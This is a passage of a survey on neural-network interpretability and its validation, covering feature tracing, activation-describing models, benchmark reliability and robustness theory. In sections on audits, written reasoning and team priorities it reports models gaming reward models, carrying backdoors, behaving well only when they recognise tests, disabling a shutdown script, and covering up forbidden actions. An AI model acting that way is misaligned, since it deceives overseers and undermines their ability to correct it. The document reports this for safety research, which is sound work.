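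The method has since worked on much larger models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, some of which appeared relevant to safety. Explaining a model's answer also requires knowing how the features affect one another.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

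*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced these effects in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers replaced the neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts its output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activity it reads. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

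The replacement only approximates the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of these prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce and copy the attention pattern from the original model. The output then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

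With the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the second feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. The map of these contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

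In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. Together, these two groups activated "say Austin" features. "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

Because the graph describes the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left those for saying a capital largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" did the reverse. The changes also altered the model's answer:

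| Change to internal activity | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Sacramento |

The changed answers are the strongest evidence. The way the method holds earlier layers fixed forced some of the internal effects to match the graph, but it did not guarantee the answer "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Some doubt remains because the "California" features could themselves carry some information about Sacramento.

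The direct connection is less certain than the two-step route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of steps as several single steps. This error would hide a two-step route rather than create a false one. *ADAG* (2026) cites a very similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models.

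The Dallas trace shows that a large model can answer a question through an unstated intermediate step, and it identifies that step. It does not show how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of the total, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why.

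### Networks that describe activity in words

Labelling features takes time, so some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations directly. One kind, called an activation oracle, answers questions about a set of activations, such as what instructions the model had received. Developers train these oracles on questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activations. Training them to reconstruct that text also improves their answers, but they still have to generalise when asked about something that no text reveals, such as a suspicion the model has not expressed.

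Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, V, turns an activation h into a written description, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V initially produces nonsense, so both copies start by training on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards V for descriptions that help R reconstruct the activation. R recovers about 30–40% of the variation in activations after the first stage and 60–80% after the full training.

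The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. R rebuilt the activations almost as well from these versions, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They found training data that fitted this explanation,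 which is better evidence for it than the descriptions are.

Editing a description can also change what the model writes. When Claude was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, the description of its activity at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words to mouse words, used R to convert both the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house".

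Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across several tokens. These checks covered claims about the text, which anyone can verify. Claims about the model's reasoning may differ in accuracy.

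### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, gives a list of single words instead of a description. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the calculation for layer ℓ:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

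The first line defines J, which measures how a small change in activity at token t would change the last layer's activity at the same token or any later one, t′. Averaging over many positions in a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. The second line applies J to an activation, rescales the result (norm), and uses the model's output weights, U, to score every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

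For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

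This experiment also addressed the doubt that, in the Sacramento result, the direction for the intermediate concept might already contain the answer. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping "8" for "6". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it calculates the answer.

Results on other models are mixed. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include a partial replication on an open model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that an older, simpler lens did better at nearly every layer of two small models.

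The lens can express at most 10% of the variation in a network's activity at any layer as a short list of words, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly meaningless. The activity it can express still has a large influence on some tasks. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers isolated the activity that represented the intermediate concept and split it into the part visible to the lens and a much larger remainder. Swapping the visible part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder.

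On other tasks, what was visible in the lens made little difference. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it. Some computations did not appear in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed length, it broke them at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens.

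## Tests of whether explanations of networks are true

An explanation of a network can be clear and plausible but still wrong, like the description of Claude's activity that named a historical source the text never mentioned. Researchers have begun to test the methods that produce explanations. Some scramble a network and check whether the explanation changes. Others ask people to predict how a unit will behave, or train a model to hold a secret and see who can find it. Heat maps and sparse autoencoders have both done worse on such tests than their popularity suggests, while searches for planted secrets have often succeeded.

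### Heat maps of important pixels

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel of a picture by how much it mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here S is the score of the chosen category and xᵢ is the pixel's value. A high importance means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Another measure of importance multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which in a linear network gives the pixel's contribution to the score.

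The imaginary cow detector has weights of 0.4 for outline and 0.8 for grass, so its gradient is 0.4 and 0.8 for every picture. In the meadow picture, half the outline is in view and grass fills the background. Multiplying the weights by these inputs gives 0.2 for outline and 0.8 for grass, which add up to the score of 1. This map would correctly show that the detector uses grass as a shortcut. In a deep network, however, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and raw gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have invented many ways to make them look cleaner.

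Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the last. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change too. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions where activity in the last convolutional layer supports the answer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, produced almost the same map after the team randomised the upper layers. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training.

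The team also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Some methods still produced maps that neatly outlined the object, which would suggest to a viewer that the network had learned to recognise it. A method can pass these tests and still be wrong, because its maps can change with the weights but highlight the wrong pixels.

### What people can tell about a single unit

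Another way to explain a network is to show people the pictures that activate one of its units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how much people learn from this. Online workers saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

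The team tested about 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks and collected 76,000 answers that passed its quality checks. It had reason to expect larger networks to do better, because a network with more units has less need for superposition and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

Neither larger networks nor more training data improved people's accuracy. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Training on 400 million captioned pictures instead of ImageNet made no practical difference. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

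Even 80% overstates how well people understood a unit's usual behaviour, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated it most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme pictures, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, and accuracy dropped sharply. It fell almost to guessing when the examples were synthetic images, which a program had adjusted to activate the unit as much as possible.

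These networks are tiny by current standards, and the test assumes that each unit has a meaning of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a better explanation method might have made the same units easier to understand.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find real features

Sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into features, are difficult to check because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activity from features they had chosen. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on this activity, each with room for 3,200 features.

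The usual measure of success is how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activity x:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A perfect reconstruction x̂ scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs scored about 0.67, but one of them, BatchTopK, had found only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which strictly limits how many features can be active for each input, found 99.9% of them.

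In real text, some features are thousands of times more common than others. When the team reproduced this pattern, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can rebuild most of the activity while missing nearly all the rare features. This matters for safety work because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a rare feature.

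Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea behind the heat-map tests to real language models. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions could move only a limited distance from where they began.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
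| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, a language model describes a feature from examples, and the score depends on how well the description predicts where the feature is active in new text.

The results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude. They don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, because even the partly random autoencoders had plenty of room to learn. In the version described above, their directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 (1 would mean that they point the same way). A turn of 37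 degrees is enough to raise a direction's similarity to any chosen target to about 0.6.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of these scores come from a standard set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six of its tests five times each on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For the score based on descriptions in words, differences smaller than 0.016 mean little. The gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is larger than that, so full training probably helps a little. However, the threshold accounts only for randomness in the test, not for variation between training runs.

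Two of the tests were misleading. Both remove selected features and measure the effect on simple classifiers, and at some settings both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Taken literally, those scores would rank an untrained autoencoder best. The most reliable test checks whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, using 113 datasets instead of the original five. Even this test separated variants of the same design poorly. When Chanin compared four variants, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

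Noisy tests weaken the arguments against autoencoders as well as the arguments for them. If a test cannot distinguish a good autoencoder from a slightly worse one, nearly equal scores for trained and partly random versions are weak evidence that they are equally good.

Another test is whether two autoencoders trained on the same model find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on a model's activity over relatively few tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so two autoencoders can evidently perform similarly with largely different features.

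Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little of the useful signal and fall into groups, each covering the same small part of the activity in every run. Similarly, one person might describe a rectangle by its height and width, and another by its area and the ratio of its sides. Their descriptions share no measurements but contain the same information. On this view, a group of features can be real even if the division into individual features is arbitrary. This is only a partial defence, because it does little to support an explanation that depends on one particular feature.

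Practical tasks can test an explanation without anyone knowing the true features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. Results were also poor when the team used the features to make a model forget a subject. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person. The team recommends using them for discovery, and building a purpose-made dataset once there is something specific to study.

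### Searches for a planted objective

Researchers can also create the ground truth by training a hidden property into a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. For instance, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

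Three of the teams found it. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen conversations. This makes it hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed, because searching the training data could reveal a great deal by itself.

Later methods depend less on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents written descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activity. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without access to the training data. This makes the result more useful to outside auditors, who seldom see that data.

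Individual neurons can also help auditors find planted behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The neurons that had changed helped to find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

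In all these trials, the investigators knew there was probably something to find. The planted behaviour also came from a separate round of training, so it may have left a clearer trace than an objective that develops gradually during ordinary training. Success in these trials is good evidence that a method can find hidden behaviour, but finding nothing in an ordinary model would be much weaker evidence that nothing is there.

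### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not explain the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a user thought the answer was C. Only the hint differed between the two versions of a question, so when the model's answer changed, they knew the hint had swayed it. They then checked whether the written reasoning in those cases mentioned the hint. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

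Both models are long out of date, but the problem seems to have grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A model with this ability can leave more of its work out of its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for catching problems than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

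Models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which descriptions of its activity indicated that it had identified a situation as an evaluation, although it did not write this. An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have taken the model's good behaviour at face value.

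Written reasoning can still suggest the right explanation. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working through a list of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggested that the cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. To test this explanation, the team added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

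### The dispute over readable neurons

Most of the methods above assume that individual neurons are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire, argues that this assumption is wrong. Cammarata helped to produce some of the early evidence for superposition when he was at OpenAI. His essay returns to that evidence, which came from Inception v1, also known as GoogLeNet, the network that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

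The best-known example was the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now contends that it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Another example was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata says none does.

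He blames the messy last layers of Inception v1 on faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained it with newer design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated things as superposition predicts for a network short of neurons.

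Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. An earlier project that Cammarata started found good explanations for 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2. He thinks most of the remaining confusion arises because neurons pick up related meanings as they train. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

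Two other studies support parts of this case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the same company, presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If weak activations have so little effect, many of a neuron's apparent extra meanings are also unimportant.

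In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so reading one neuron explains only a small part of an answer.

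Critics mainly question how much this helps. In the MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because identifying a neuron's main function is much easier than working out how it combines with all the others to produce an answer.

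The 90% also depends on judgement, since Cammarata says it varies with how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as related. People are good at finding such links afterwards. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful to them as individual units. Predictions made in advance are a better test. Tigges and colleagues check whether a description predicts when its neuron will be active, and they also compare neurons with random directions.

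Zimmermann and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Cammarata's, since newer designs made units no easier for their participants to understand. The results may differ because the participants had only 18 pictures and a few seconds of attention, while Cammarata had months and much better tools. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people cannot predict a unit's more ordinary activity is directly relevant to any estimate that relies on strong activations.

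testingthewaters accepts much of Goodfire's work but recalls why people wanted to understand networks in the first place. They hoped to explain what a model does in unexpected situations, and to predict problems before they appeared. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on familiar text may not fit on inputs of a new kind, which are the ones that matter most for that purpose.

### Why two teams gave up full reverse-engineering as their main aim

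In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they would stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and work instead on specific safety problems where they could measure success. They were disappointed by how little the ambitious approach had achieved, in their own work and in others'. Most existing techniques also worked poorly for studying what the team cared about most, which was how large models act over many steps and reason at length.

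The team had found it hard to tell whether it was making progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding a model. The team now tests its work on tasks that have a clear outcome. Some projects start from such a task, while others start from curiosity and must later prove useful on one. The team also tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model questions and reading its written reasoning.

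In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda put Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first among the cases that had helped persuade him to make the change. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that represented being evaluated and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better at this than the simpler method, despite years of work on them.

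Some readers objected, including one who commented that the most important discoveries rarely come from asking what will be useful within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true and say members of the team disagree about it. They want some researchers to continue with the ambitious approach, but think too many are drawn to it because it is intellectually satisfying.

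Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey announced on December 3, 2026 that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Developers also need ways to monitor models' internal activity directly as their written reasoning becomes less informative. The team still does basic research, but it studies how models think and generalise as well as their smallest parts.

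Neither team has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say that more time and investment might make it work. If Cammarata is right about neurons, it should be easier than either team had come to expect. But both teams have turned to problems that must be solved before anyone has a complete account of a network, and the Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that a partial account can be enough to correct a misleading safety test.

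## What mathematical theory proves and assumes

Nobody can yet explain a large network completely, so theorists prove theorems about simpler networks and data. These theorems show that gradient descent can ignore a perfectly reliable cue and that making a network robust can reduce its accuracy even with unlimited data. Each proof holds only for its own simplified data, so experiments are needed to show whether the same thing happens with photographs and text.

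### Why gradient descent prefers simple cues

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight cuts are needed to separate two categories with it, where fewer cuts mean a simpler cue. They found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest cue.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cows and the rest show sheep or elephants. Cows stand on grass in 95% of their pictures, and the other animals stand on bare ground in 95% of theirs, so a single threshold on the amount of grass classifies 95% of the pictures correctly. Body size separates the cows perfectly but needs two thresholds, because sheep are smaller than cows and elephants are larger.

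Let the label be +1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. Grass counts as +1 and bare ground as −1, while size is −1 for sheep, 0 for cows and +1 for elephants. When all the weights are close to zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of label × cue. For grass, that average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For size, cows contribute 0. If sheep and elephants are equally common, sheep contribute +0.25 and elephants −0.25, so the average is 0. The first steps therefore raise the weight on grass and leave the weight on size unchanged.

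A network with hidden units could use size, with one unit for small animals and another for large ones. But its weights start small and random. If it also has many irrelevant inputs, those inputs largely determine which units are active, so the contributions of sheep and elephants still nearly cancel. Meanwhile, learning to use grass removes most of the loss, which shrinks the gradient.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their data had two perfectly reliable cues, one needing a single cut to separate the classes and the other needing two, along with many inputs of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, each hidden unit's weight on the simpler cue exceeds its weight on the other by a factor of roughly √d or more, where d is the number of inputs. The network is almost always right on new data of the same kind, so an ordinary test would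 not reveal its reliance on the simpler cue.

Their experiments also tested an unreliable simple cue, which the theorem does not cover. They trained small networks on one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and 49 cues that were always right but needed six cuts each. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the others and scored 100%. Networks trained with it scored 94–95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when it was scrambled. Their training accuracy was above 98%, which suggests that they memorised most of the examples the simple cue got wrong instead of learning the better cues.

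Larger networks did the same with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Each picture paired a zero with a car or a one with a truck. ResNet-50 and three other designs used only the digit, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone. Averaging several networks, which helped language models, did not help here because the networks all relied on the same cue.

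The bias seems less extreme on natural pictures. Retraining only the last layer succeeds on Waterbirds, which shows that the earlier layers had detected the bird as well as the background. It is also hard to say what counts as a simple cue in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. Their paper gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

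Simplicity bias can do harm even without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group, even with balanced data, just because that group's examples are more complex for it.

### When robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness on some data. Each example in its data has one strong cue, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and d weak cues. Each weak cue has a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

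With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak cue is right only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore use the weak cues. But an attacker who can shift every cue by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03 times the label, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time and barely affects the strong cue.

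The theorem states that a classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary data is right under this attack at most e × p ÷ (1 − p) of the time. With p = 0.95, that is 19e. Counting examples shows why:

- Among 10,000 ordinary examples, the strong cue is wrong in about 500. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak cues in at least 400 of those 500.
- Under attack, the strong cue is right in 9,500 examples while the weak cues point the wrong way. These look just like the 500 ordinary examples in which the cues disagree, so the classifier again follows the weak cues at least 80% of the time. It is right in at most 1,900.
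- In the other 500 attacked examples, both cues are wrong. If the classifier used up its 100 mistakes on the ordinary examples with conflicting cues, it gets all of these wrong, leaving it at 19%.

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy could reach at most 76% under attack. One that uses only the strong cue scores 95% on both.

More data can't remove this conflict, because it comes from the data's structure, not from errors in learning. It disappears if the strong cue is perfect, since a classifier can then be accurate and robust by using that cue alone. It also nearly disappears if the attacker is weak. After a shift of 0.01, the average of the weak cues is still right 97.7% of the time. When training examples are scarce, adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy, because the altered pictures work like extra data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this increase with handwritten digits.

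Real networks do show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By its fitted formula, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a change about a third as large as fooling one with 60% accuracy.

The theorem assumes data for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. People seem to be both on most pictures, so these results do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile cues even where a robust solution exists. Adversarial training would then still lower accuracy by removing those cues, but a better method might avoid the loss.

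### Why robust learning can need more examples

Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two bell-shaped groups of data with opposite averages. Suppose each example has 10,000 values, and each value averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use the values of one labelled example as weights, reversing their signs if the example comes from the negative group.

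A new example from the positive group then gets an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who can change each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, and the classifier then does no better than guessing.

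Averaging four labelled examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces their average size to about 2.2. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,400, leaving 4,600. That is more than three times the score's new standard deviation, so the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of inputs, d, but slowly enough that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. They proved that robust accuracy then requires a number of examples proportional to about ε²√d, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input. For a fixed ε, 100 times as many inputs require about ten times as many examples. This lower bound applies to every learning method.

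A classifier may not need extra training data to be robust when every input value is either +1 or −1, because it can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which erases small attacks. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to classify them robustly. On CIFAR-10, where rounding doesn't help, a network fitted its training pictures even under attack but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test pictures, compared with about 87% of ordinary ones.

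The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into how often the model's answer to the unaltered input is wrong and how often a small change to that input alters the answer. Only the first requires labels to measure. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which extra training data lowers a robust model's accuracy on ordinary examples.

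### Why smooth fitting takes so many parameters

A network with as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as training examples can generally fit every label. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

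L ≥ √(n × d ÷ p)

for n examples and p parameters. For 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels each, a network with 60,000 parameters would have an L of at least 28. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

The proof starts with the probability that a single function, chosen before seeing the data, fits random labels. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of many inputs takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. A smooth function is therefore unlikely to be +1 on one large set of random examples and −1 on another. The chance that it fits all n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p clearly different functions, so some function is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law L ≥ √(nd/p).

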